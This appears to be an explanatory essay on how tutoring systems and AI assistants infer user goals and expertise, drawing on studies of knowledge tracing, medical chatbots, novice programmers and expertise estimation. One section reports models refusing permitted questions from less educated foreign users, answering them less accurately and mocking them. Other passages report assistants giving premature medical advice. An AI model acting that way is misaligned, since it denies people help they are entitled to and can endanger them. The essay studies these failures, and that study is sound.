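Many tutoring systems use a much simpler model. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which the psychologists Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s, uses a student's series of right and wrong answers to estimate the probability that the student has mastered a skill. It has four parameters: the initial probability of mastery (L), the probability that a student who has mastered the skill answers wrongly for any reason (S, for "slip"), the probability that a student who has not mastered it answers correctly (G, for "guess"), and the probability of learning the skill at each attempt (T).

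After each answer, the model updates L by Bayes' rule:

P(mastered | right) = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

P(mastered | wrong) = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then allows for learning, which gives the value of L for the next question:

new L = P(mastered | answer) + [1 − P(mastered | answer)] × T

With L = 0.4, S = 0.1, G = 0.2 and T = 0.1, an answer of x = 7 lowers the probability of mastery to 0.04 / 0.52 = 0.08, and the allowance for learning then raises it to 0.17. A correct answer to the next equation raises it to 0.53.

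The calculation would be the same for any other wrong answer. Knowledge tracing can therefore show that a student needs more practice at moving terms, but not that the student keeps the sign when moving them. Designers can track a separate skill for each step, but the method still records only whether the step was right.

Knowledge tracing has the advantage of expecting students to improve. The algebra model assumes that skills stay the same throughout the equations it analyses, so it treats a student who makes a sign error three times and then works out the rule like one who makes the error at random. Knowledge tracing also takes far less work to set up, because it doesn't need a list of possible mal-rules. *Assessing Mathematics Misunderstandings* identifies that list as the main obstacle to using inverse planning in a new subject, and shows that an existing model of errors in fraction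 arithmetic can supply it. Knowledge tracing and inverse planning seem to me more complementary than their different traditions suggest.

### Language models as diagnosticians

Language models can read students' own explanations, which neither PROUST nor the algebra model could do. The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025) describes a competition to diagnose the errors of students aged 9 to 14. The students answered multiple-choice maths questions and explained their choices in writing. Fifteen annotators with tutoring experience labelled each explanation as correct, as showing a particular misconception, or as wrong in some other way. More than 1,850 teams built systems to predict the labels.

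Each system could make three guesses, scoring 1 if the first was right, a half if the second was and a third if the third was. The best systems, which combined several large language models, averaged over 0.948. To reach that average, their first guess had to be right at least about 90% of the time, because any other answer scored at most a half. The top 1,000 entries all scored above 0.941, so the result didn't depend on one unusually skilled team.

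Comparing the competition score with PROUST's 94% is not very informative, because the competition score includes correct explanations and so isn't a detection rate for misconceptions. The training and test data also came from the same 15 questions, so teams could limit their guesses to misconceptions that students had already shown on a given question. Much like PROUST, the systems recognised known errors in known exercises, but they learned from labelled examples instead of using handwritten plans. The Learning Agency suggests testing them on new questions.

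Tutors can sometimes reply well to a mistake without diagnosing it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o analyse conversations between maths tutors and students and write down the steps that expert tutors seemed to follow. People with no experience of tutoring maths then wrote better replies to students' mistakes with this guidance than with experts' own guidance.

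In one of the conversations, a student answers 99 to 6 × 9 + 2. In one reply, GPT-4o writes that it sees where the confusion might have come from, but then only works through the sum to 56. None of the sample replies for this case suggests how the student got 99. The researchers scored replies on how useful, caring and human they sounded, so a tutor could score well without knowing what the student had misunderstood. That may be good enough for a single sum, but if the student has a mal-rule, the same error will return in the next exercise.

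### Help without an exercise

PROUST chooses the explanation with the fewest and least severe bugs. This rule works because the exercise rules out the simplest explanation, that the program does exactly what the student wanted. Nothing rules that out for the spreadsheet user who presses Delete, so a spreadsheet system that used the same rule would always infer that the user wanted the figures gone and would never offer to restore them.

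A catalogue of specific errors is still useful. Tutorials could help build one for a spreadsheet by showing how many people press Delete when told to hide a column. But they can't show how often people want to delete a column in their own work, and people who follow tutorials may differ from those who don't.

PROUST's use of context carries over better. It inferred what ValidDays meant partly from how a line near the end of the program used it. A spreadsheet assistant could likewise check whether a total elsewhere in the file depends on the deleted figures. If one does, the deletion is more likely to be an error, although an expert may be about to rewrite the total.

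Johnson and Soloway accepted that some programs would remain ambiguous without a dialogue with the student, and recommended a human teacher for the cases PROUST couldn't handle. An assistant for everyday work will encounter such cases more often, usually with no teacher available, but it can ask the user.

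## How language assistants read requests from novices

A user who types "get rid of column C" may want the column deleted or hidden. The methods described so far would list both goals and calculate a probability for each. A language assistant such as ChatGPT has no such list and no explicit β. Its developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then train it further on example answers and human feedback.

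The assistant's reply still depends on some reading of the request. Some of the people who write "get rid of" want deletion and others want hiding, and different replies suit them. A model that has learned these patterns well will behave as if it had weighed the goals:

P(reply | request) = Σ P(goal | request) × P(reply | request, goal)

The sum runs over all possible goals. P(goal | request) depends on how people with each goal phrase their requests, and therefore on who wrote the training data. Suppose again that nine users in ten want the column hidden, and that 95% of those who want it deleted write "get rid of". Among users who want it hidden, 60% of newcomers also write "get rid of", but only 5% of practised users do, because they know the word "hide". Given this request, a model trained only on newcomers' requests would assign deletion a probability of 0.15. A model trained on data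 in which 95% of the writers are practised would assign it 0.58, and would delete the column even though most newcomers who write this want it hidden. The mix of writers in the training data plays the same role as the prior over competence in joint inference. This calculation ignores the clues a real model can pick up about who is writing.

Skilled writers probably dominate the training data. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, point out that models learn to program largely from professional code, so they may work less well for people who lack professional vocabulary. Liu and colleagues add that editors remove mistakes and fallacies from books, articles and blog posts before they become training data. They also suspect that people who rate answers reward those that match how they expect others to behave, which may differ from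 how others do behave. These explanations are plausible, but neither group tested them by changing the training data.

An assistant can fail a novice by misreading a request or by not having the information it needs. If the user writes "get rid of column C for the printout" and the assistant deletes the column, it has misread a request that contained enough information to identify the goal. If the user doesn't mention the printout, even an ideal assistant can only guess. A better model of users helps the assistant misread fewer requests, but the user still has to supply any missing information.

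### A medical trial with 1,298 people

Both failures appear in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026), a randomised trial that tested whether language models help people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

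The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each person handled up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered.

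The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario directly. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, and their results did not differ significantly from the control group's.

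The transcripts show roughly where the right answers got lost.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Averaged over the models, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points from the first row to the second, and by at least another 34 from the second to the third. Participants could also name conditions that the model hadn't mentioned, so these figures don't track individual answers from one stage to the next. But they suggest that the larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

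Missing information helps explain the first drop. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, but nine did not. Some users asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to discuss. As Bean and colleagues note, doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

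The models also misread some messages. Two replies focused on a term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia" in one conversation. Two other users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain) in very similar words, but one reply sent the user to emergency care and the other told the user to lie down in a dark room. Missing information seems to have been the more common problem in this sample, although 30 transcripts are too few for a reliable comparison.

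The second drop is a different kind of failure, because the model had already suggested a right answer. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than random picks from the model's suggestions. Participants lacked the medical expertise needed to choose between possible diagnoses, which is why they were using the model.

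The participants were healthy people playing patients, which could have affected the results in either direction. They had a written description of their symptoms, which real patients don't. But if asked something unexpected, they could only look for the answer in the scenario, whereas a real patient could check, for example, whether their neck is stiff.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario did not predict how well real people would do, and their success at choosing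 the course of action was only weakly related to real people's.

Scores on medical exam questions predicted participants' performance no better. The models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. A developer who relied on exam questions or simulated patients would therefore have had little warning of the trial's results.

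### Newer models and vague first messages

All three models in the trial were available by August 2024, when data collection began. Current models know more medicine, but that doesn't establish that they can infer more from a poor description. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, argue that most medical tests don't measure this ability because they start from a problem that somebody has already described clearly.

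Their opening example is the message "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning", which they sent to ChatGPT in July 2026. The reply gave advice on fluids and bland food, then warning signs, then questions, including one about major medical conditions. A patient who felt too ill to read that far might conclude they had food poisoning and go to bed. If the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, the vomiting could be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a medical emergency.

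The researchers then wrote four cases that each began with a vague message and revealed the danger later. They ran them on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, chosen to approximate the companies' consumer assistants. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. The exception was the case that began "chest hurt", for which all three models started with emergency warnings and questions. The models were therefore most likely to start with home-care advice when the patient's description made the problem sound harmless.

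When the models were given a short instruction to ask the few questions most likely to affect urgency before giving any advice, the number of premature replies fell from nine to zero. So the models could ask first but didn't by default. The instruction was less successful at getting them to ask the right question. Only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply to the vomiting patient, compared with none before.

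An assistant that overestimates how well people describe their problems can turn missing information into a misreading. Suppose that one in ten people who send the message about food poisoning has diabetes, and that the assistant assumes a person with diabetes would mention it 95% of the time. When the message doesn't mention it, the probability of diabetes falls to:

0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) = 0.006

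If people with diabetes would actually mention it only 30% of the time, the correct figure is:

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 0.07

The assistant treated the patient's silence as good evidence that nothing else was wrong, and underestimated the risk by a factor of about 13. Assuming a high β for a clumsy user's keypresses is the same error, except that here the relevant skill is knowing what to say.

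Even when a model receives the information it needs, it may not use it properly. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models on medical conversations that revealed evidence gradually. Clinicians had written some of the conversations, and a language model had generated others from emergency-department records. The models anchored on the patient's first complaint and did not properly account for later evidence. If a novice's first message misdescribes the problem, answering follow-up questions may therefore not be enough to correct the model's reading of it.

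Neither study involved members of the public, so neither repeats the trial. Hua and colleagues ran each scripted case only once per model and condition, and they acknowledge that some early advice may be reasonable. Their results show that newer models still tend to answer vague messages too soon, but not how often this would harm real people. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better medical knowledge will help people who use the models, and these studies don't settle that.

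### What beginning programmers leave out

Earlier studies of student programmers examined more directly why novices' requests fail. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 120 students at three US colleges who had completed one introductory programming course. Each student described eight small programs in words, and a language model tried to write the code from each description. The students saw examples of each program's inputs and outputs instead of a written description, so they couldn't copy the wording. The website tested the generated code automatically, so they didn't have to judge it themselves. They still struggled, even though they had solved similar problems in their course.

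The students tended to blame their wording. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu et al., 2024) tested this explanation on 1,749 prompts that 80 of the students had written. In one problem, the program has to calculate a grocery bill from a list of items and a tax rate. One student's prompt was, in effect, to multiply each item's quantity by its price, add up the results and multiply the total by one plus the tax rate. For a basket costing $14.43 and a tax rate of 7%, this gives 15.4401, but the test expected 15.44. The student then added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, and the new program passed every test.

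To measure the effect of wording, the researchers replaced technical terms in the prompts, such as "integers", with the students' usual alternatives, such as "whole numbers", and vice versa. They then compared how often two versions of Llama 3.1 produced correct code. Most of the 65 substitutions made little difference. Some non-standard terms reduced the success rate, but replacing a non-standard term with the technical one rarely improved it.

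Missing information mattered much more. Teachers listed the facts a good prompt for each problem should contain, such as the need to round, and the researchers tracked these facts through 303 sequences of attempts. Prompts that lacked one of them almost always failed. Students often got stuck because they reworded what they had already said instead of adding what was missing. On the grocery problem, one student's first prompt left out the rounding and another detail. The student made a trivial change, elaborated on a point that was already clear, then added the other detail and gave up. Other students succeeded from the same position by adding the instruction to round.

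Poor terminology was associated with failure, but mostly because the students who used it also left out information. This weakens the idea that training on professional code puts novices at a disadvantage mainly because of its vocabulary. Experts' requests seem to work better largely because experts know which details the model can't be expected to infer. An assistant that judged competence by vocabulary would therefore miss the main difficulty.

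Which details are missing depends partly on the reader. A person who saw that the program was called "total_bill" might well round the answer to the nearest cent without being told. The students in these studies used code-davinci-002, which is now several generations old, and a current model would probably fill in more such conventions. That should help novices who want the conventional result, but it can't help when the missing detail is a choice only the user can make, such as whether to delete a column permanently.

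### When users misunderstand the assistant

Some users leave information out because they think the assistant already has it. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for signs of this in 500 conversations about Python programming. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats by people who used ChatGPT's models free of charge in return for sharing their transcripts. The researchers knew that this version of the chatbot couldn't open web pages, run code, receive files or remember earlier conversations.

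Users wrote as if the model could visit web addresses, run programs, produce non-text output and reach files on their computers, although it could not. Someone who pastes in a link to a library's documentation believes they have supplied the information, but the model has received only the address. Other users asked for help with a broken program without describing the error or the system it ran on, which suggests that they didn't know what the model would need to find the fault.

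These are false beliefs about the tool, like the newcomer's belief that Delete hides columns, but they are harder for the user to discover because the assistant may produce a plausible answer without having read the page. One of the paper's authors also describes a chatbot that told a user a task would take several weeks, and the user came back weeks later to ask how it was going.

Transcripts can't prove what a user believed. Someone who pastes in a link may just be testing whether it works, so the researchers call their findings potential misconceptions. WildChat is also anonymous, so nobody knows how many of these users were beginners. Many current assistants can search the web and run code, so some of these beliefs are now correct. But abilities differ between products and settings, so a user who learns what one assistant can do may be wrong about another.

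### Failures that users do not report

A novice who gets a poor answer may not notice or say so. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied this in about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. A language model rated the user's skill with AI in each conversation on a four-level scale, and other models checked for signs of failure. A failure was "visible" if the user reacted to it and "invisible" if the conversation seemed to end well but had not met the user's goal. One kind of invisible failure is the "silent mismatch", in which the assistant pursues a different goal from the user's but gives an answer so plausible that neither side mentions the mismatch, which makes the assistant especially unlikely to correct it.

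The most skilled users attempted harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. They also failed more often, with at least one sign of failure in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled. But 59% of their failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled. Skilled users refined their requests and challenged poor answers, while the least skilled mostly accepted what they got. In a statistical model that accounted for complexity, length and subject, more skilled users were more likely to succeed.

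Invisible failures made up 86% of all failures for the least skilled group and 22% for the most skilled. The gap is smaller as a share of all conversations, at 21% and 14%. Visible failures occurred in 3% of the least skilled group's conversations and 38% of the most skilled group's, so a developer who counted only complaints would think that the assistant rarely failed beginners.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, because the skill ratings depended on behaviour that also makes failures visible, such as refining a request and questioning an answer. Each rating also covers a single conversation, so an expert who asks one simple question and leaves may count as unskilled. Language models supplied all the labels, and they might have missed the same silent mismatches that the assistant missed.

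The study measured skill with AI, not domain expertise. A doctor who is new to chatbots might accept a poor reply about a spreadsheet but immediately notice a wrong dose. Still, the results are another reason not to treat a user's silence as approval, especially after a long written answer, where errors are harder to see than a missing column.

### How rational models expect people to be

Liu and colleagues found that language models predict more rational choices than people actually make, which could explain some misreadings of novices. Their study used thousands of human choices between gambles, such as a guaranteed $5 or an even chance of $10. As a benchmark for rational choice, they used the gamble with the higher expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. People's choices correlated with this benchmark at 0.48, while the predictions GPT-4o made after reasoning step by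 step correlated with it at 0.94.

Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions did not closely match either the benchmark or people's choices. When asked to predict how monkeys would choose, GPT-4o made less rational predictions, which were closer to what people had done.

In a second task, the models were given a person's choice among several bags of sweets and rated how strongly it suggested that the person liked one particular sweet. Inverse planning describes this kind of goal inference. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers, who also assume that people choose rationally. An assistant can therefore misread people in the same way that other people do, and human raters may not notice the error.

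Those models date from 2024, and few later studies have directly tested predictions of human behaviour. One such study used a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If everyone else picks at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If everyone else guesses 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads towards zero. A player who expects too much reasoning from the others will guess too low. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, models often lost this way, whether their opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

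Simulations of human participants show a similar tendency. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models that played participants in business experiments reproduced the direction of several human biases, but on average made decisions closer to optimal than people did.

Other recent papers measure how models choose for themselves. This is weaker evidence about how they interpret users, because a model, like an economist, could choose rationally and still know that other people don't. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning before answering moves models towards the option with the highest expected value. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found the same broad difference across 20 models, with reasoning models more rational than conversational ones.

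The trend doesn't hold everywhere. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard product and a more expensive one. Describing the purchase as a treat made every model more likely to choose the expensive product, as it does with people. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced such effects. But the models' departures from rationality didn't reliably match those of people, since the models usually didn't change how they weighed price and quality in the way that people do.

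Some newer models are good at tracking what another person believes. In a study from the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was almost perfect at judging what characters in a story believed, and its own knowledge of the facts did not bias its answers. That ability should help when a user has a false belief about a spreadsheet. But the story specifies what each character has seen, while an assistant has to work out what a user knows.

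*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested how well more than 20 models could estimate the difficulty of exam questions for students, in subjects including medicine and mathematics. The models' estimates were closer to one another than to the difficulty students actually had, and larger models were not reliably better. Models that were good at answering the questions were often worse at judging their difficulty, even when the researchers told them to answer as a student of a particular ability. An assistant that can't tell what beginners find hard is also likely to misjudge which details they will leave out of a request.

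## Judging a user's expertise from conversation

An assistant that knew how much a user understood could allow for what the user was likely to leave out or get wrong. Some developers therefore try to estimate domain expertise from the conversation. They mostly use passive inference, which relies on what the user writes, without asking the user questions. Technical vocabulary and long, detailed messages are the obvious clues, but both can mislead.

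### When novices sound like experts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, looked for signs of expertise in requests to an assistant for a business software platform. They began with 1,198 everyday queries from intermediate and expert users. Experts wrote slightly longer queries, used more of the platform's technical terms and got higher expertise ratings from a language model. The researchers assumed that novices would write even shorter queries with even less jargon.

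They then gave users of the platform timed certification questions to answer with the assistant's help, and analysed the results from five novices, four intermediate users and four experts. The table shows the averages for both sets of queries. The language model's ratings run from 0 (novice) to 2 (expert).

| | Everyday: intermediate | Everyday: expert | Exam: novice | Exam: intermediate | Exam: expert |
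|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 9.7 | 11.0 | 20.1 | 9.3 | 10.8 |
| Technical terms | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.97 | 1.60 | 1.22 |
| Language model's rating | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

In the exam, the novices looked the most expert on all three measures. Their queries followed the wording of the exam questions, often verbatim, although the researchers had told them not to copy. Li and colleagues suggest that the novices didn't know enough to break a question into parts, so they submitted the whole question.

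Thirteen people are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but the same thing could easily happen outside an exam. Novices often take their words from an error message, a homework sheet or an email from the accountant. Suppose half of an assistant's users are experts, and 60% of experts' requests contain a technical term, compared with 20% of novices'. A technical term raises the probability that the user is an expert from 0.50 to 0.75. If the novices are copying from an assignment and 80% of their requests contain such a term, it instead lowers the probability to 0.43. To interpret the term, the assistant has to know where it came from, and it often can't tell from the words alone. Collecting more messages may not help, because a novice who copies one question will probably copy the next.

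An assistant that judged these novices by their wording would have given them short answers full of jargon. The study's assistant avoided this because the researchers had set each person's expertise level in advance, based on their job and experience. The novices still found its longer explanations hard to use under time pressure. When four of them later compared answers to their own queries without a time limit, they rated the personalised answer more helpful 79% of the time. The best answer for a novice therefore depends on the situation as well as their expertise.

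### Vocabulary and length in ordinary conversation

Wording carries a little information about expertise when users have no exam text to copy. Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025), in *RecQuest*, collected 515 conversations in which people used a shopping assistant to find a product that fitted a short story, such as a camera for photographing distant birds. Participants first took a test of their knowledge of the product, which measured their expertise independently of the conversation. The researchers counted the top fifth of scorers as experts and the bottom fifth as novices.

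The experts averaged 17.3 words per message and the novices 14.0. Experts mentioned 9.0 specific features per conversation, such as disc brakes, compared with 6.8 for novices. But experts also talked more about how they would use the product, so features made up 63% of what they asked for, compared with 60% for novices. We can infer very little about one person from group differences this small.

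Kostric and colleagues also asked language models to sort the users into three levels. The models were right 21% to 49% of the time, depending on the model and the instructions, compared with about 33% for random guessing. A model trained on some of the conversations reached 52%, largely by answering "intermediate". The cut-offs put roughly three fifths of people in that group, so always answering "intermediate" would probably have done about as well.

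Those conversations were short and the models fairly small, but longer records don't seem to solve the problem. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* had seven models estimate the knowledge of 27 people from years of workplace messages and compared the estimates with the people's own ratings. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average error of 21%. If ratings are spread evenly over a scale, always choosing the midpoint gives an average error of 25%. Each person had between 3 and 10,819 messages, but more messages improved the estimates only weakly.

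### Typing

People may type familiar terms more fluently than new ones, and *ExPerT* uses this as a further clue to their expertise. In its main study, 40 students of chemistry, computer science and business used a chatbot for tasks in all three subjects. They typed 1,270 queries and rated their own expertise for each one on the system's five-step scale. For every word, the system recorded how long the person held each key, the gaps between keys, the typing speed and the number of corrections. A language model then estimated the rating for each query from its text, these measurements and ten other queries that the same person had rated, together with those ratings.

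How a user typed sometimes corrected a misleading impression from the text. One self-rated expert asked to be told everything about two methods of scheduling computer tasks. From the text alone, the model classified this as a novice's request for an overview. The user's steady typing of the technical terms changed the estimate to "expert". Typing alone could also mislead, making a beginner who typed fluently look proficient.

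Using both text and typing, the system had an average error of 0.398 steps on the scale, compared with 1.162 for the best earlier method. Typing explains little of this large improvement, since the same system had an error of 0.488 using only text and 0.790 using only typing. The rest most likely comes from the ten rated examples, because the system did worse when they came from other people. In one case, the model's output cited the user's earlier ratings as its starting point. The earlier methods were also weak. Just over half of the queries were rated "novice", so a program that always answered "novice" would have had an average error of 0.95, lower than any of the earlier methods.

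The estimates were still useful for people who had rated their own expertise. Sixteen participants returned to judge new answers to their old queries. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 3.59 to answers written without regard to expertise, 3.98 to answers based on the system's estimate and 4.01 to answers based on their own rating. An assistant could get most of this benefit by asking people to rate themselves instead of recording their keystrokes.

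Asking users about their expertise would also avoid some unfair errors. *ExPerT* acknowledges that tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can change how someone types, so a specialist with a hand tremor might get an explanation meant for a beginner. Keystroke records can also help to identify a person, a privacy risk that a simple question doesn't carry.

### What users say about themselves

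In *RecQuest*, people's ratings of their own expertise matched their test scores only weakly, and many who called themselves intermediate or expert did poorly on the test. Self-rated novices found the right product 44% of the time and self-rated experts 36%. Kostric and colleagues read this as overconfidence. However, they had aimed for groups of about equal size, and with roughly 170 people in each, an eight-point gap could be chance. The gap was even smaller between people with high test scores (40%) and low ones (36%), so success at this task was a poor measure of expertise.

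The weak match with the test scores is the more important result. *ExPerT* uses self-ratings as its correct answers, so its low error shows that it can predict how people rate themselves, which isn't the same as predicting what they know.

A job title is less affected by overconfidence, but it is often too broad. Li and colleagues note that two people with the same role and experience may know quite different parts of a platform. More specific statements are probably more useful. If the accountant from the earlier example mentions both her long practice and her new program, the assistant learns that she has domain expertise but may lack skill with the tool, which it couldn't learn from "I'm an expert."

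### Asking a question that tests knowledge

*Clarify User Expertise* (August 2026) supports asking users about their expertise. Its researchers gave GPT-4o the same queries five times and had it choose one of five levels of expertise or "unknown" each time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, agreement between runs was 41 for one set of exam questions, with 28% of answers "unknown", and 31 for another, with 83% "unknown". Anyone might ask an exam question, so the text contained little evidence of the user's expertise. But an assistant that acts on a single estimate won't find out that a second run would have given a different one.

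The PASSING system questions the user before it answers. It keeps a record with five headings: what the user knows, what kind of information they rely on, how they pick out what matters, how they make decisions, and how involved they are in the outcome. After each reply, it fills in what it can and asks about something still missing. It stops asking when the record is complete or it has reached a set number of questions, then estimates the user's expertise and writes an answer to match.

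PASSING learned how to question people by practising on simulated users. Each simulated user had a map of the knowledge needed for a query, and the researchers hid more of the map for less expert users. In a later round, the users could refuse to answer badly phrased or demanding questions. A language model then identified which questions were informative and condensed the lessons into 13 strategies for what to ask and 8 for how to ask it.

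With human participants and GPT-4o, PASSING identified the right level in 69% of cases in one set and 77% in the other. The best method that didn't ask questions was right in 20% of cases in both sets. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, PASSING was right in 67% and 56% of cases. It needed about 1.2 questions on average.

The comparison with 20% is less impressive than it looks, because the test defined expertise as a property of the user, not the query. A method that saw only the query could do little better than guess among five levels. The participants were also acting out levels that the researchers had assigned, each with a list of concepts that someone at that level would know. Real novices have no such list and may confidently give wrong answers. Asking questions didn't always make the estimates more consistent. In tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with simulated users, agreement between runs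 was slightly lower with questions than without them.

The approach is still promising because the answer to a good question is better evidence of expertise than wording the user may have copied. Before deleting column C, a spreadsheet assistant could ask which other figures depend on it. Someone who knows the accounts can probably answer, while someone who copied "accumulated depreciation" from an email probably can't. Users also don't have to judge their own expertise.

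### When the answer doesn't match the user

Estimating a user's expertise is only worthwhile if a mismatch between that expertise and the level of the answers does some harm. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, studied this in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. The language model GPT-4-Turbo rated the user's expertise in each conversation from the user's messages. It then used Copilot's messages to rate both the expertise of the answers and the level of user they seemed to be written for.

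It rated 64% of users as novices and fewer than 7% as proficient or expert, but it rated Copilot's answers as proficient or expert in 77% of conversations. In 57% of conversations, the answers seemed to be written for someone more expert than the user, and in only 4% for someone less expert. This resembles the overestimation of users described earlier, but here it appears in everyday use.

The overestimation didn't seem to bother people. Users at every level of expertise, including novices, tended to be more satisfied with expert-level answers. Satisfaction fell when answers were below the user's level, and on average it became negative once they were a full level below. This pattern appeared in complex tasks, such as analysing or creating something, but not in simple ones, such as looking up a fact. Users wrote more when the answers matched their own level, perhaps because they were more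 engaged or because they had more to clear up.

The evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion that assistants should always answer like experts. A language model estimated satisfaction from the transcripts, and Potts and Sudhof found that the least skilled users mostly accept poor answers without complaint. A novice who thanks the assistant for an answer they have misunderstood would count as satisfied. Palta and colleagues also stress that their results are correlations. A correct and thorough answer is likely to look expert and to please people, even if they gain nothing from its difficulty.

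The ratings of users are also uncertain. The researchers checked 150 conversations by hand and agreed with the model at least 70% of the time, but they rated users on only three levels because they found five too hard to tell apart. Some experts who wrote short, casual messages were probably among the 64%.

These results are compatible with the *ExPerT* study, in which people preferred answers adapted to their level. Novices can want an answer based on expert knowledge and still want it in plain words. An assistant should therefore adapt its explanation to the user but keep the answer equally accurate for everyone.

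### Worse answers for some users

Language models don't always do this. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography of the person asking, so any difference in accuracy came from the biography. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 1,000 science questions for one set of biographies.

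| | No biography | US, highly educated | Iran, highly educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude 3 Opus shows the clearest sign of prejudice. Its accuracy hardly changed for a highly educated person from Iran, but fell by 26 percentage points for a less educated one. Llama 3 did worse with any of these biographies, so irrelevant text alone may have lowered its accuracy. GPT-4 was almost unaffected here, although it lost two to three points for less educated users in another set. In another test, all three models were less accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the biography described a non-native English speaker.

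Averaged over the experiments, Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Some refusals cited the risk of misleading someone with the user's background, although the model answered the same question correctly for others. When the researchers read its refusals to less educated users, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of them.

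The biographies exaggerate the problem somewhat. The researchers had GPT-4 write some of them by asking for someone "very uneducated", and few people introduce themselves that way before asking a science question. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave better. But many assistants now store facts about their users, and those facts can influence an answer even if the user didn't include them in the request.

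Users who write poorly may get worse answers even if the assistant knows nothing else about them. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese requests for help with writing into English of varying quality, then compared the answers of 34 models. They rated the English on five qualities, including spelling and organisation, each on a four-point scale. For the qualities that helped, each extra point was associated with an answer rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. For comparison, a model ten times larger gained about 0.21 points.

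This doesn't prove that the models judged the writers to be less able. They may have understood less of the request, since a clumsy translation can lose part of it, and human checkers rated the translations 4.1 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. A model that misunderstands should ask a clarifying question, whereas prejudice has to be fixed by changing the model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' design is better at detecting prejudice because the question is always equally clear.

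### Invented facts about users

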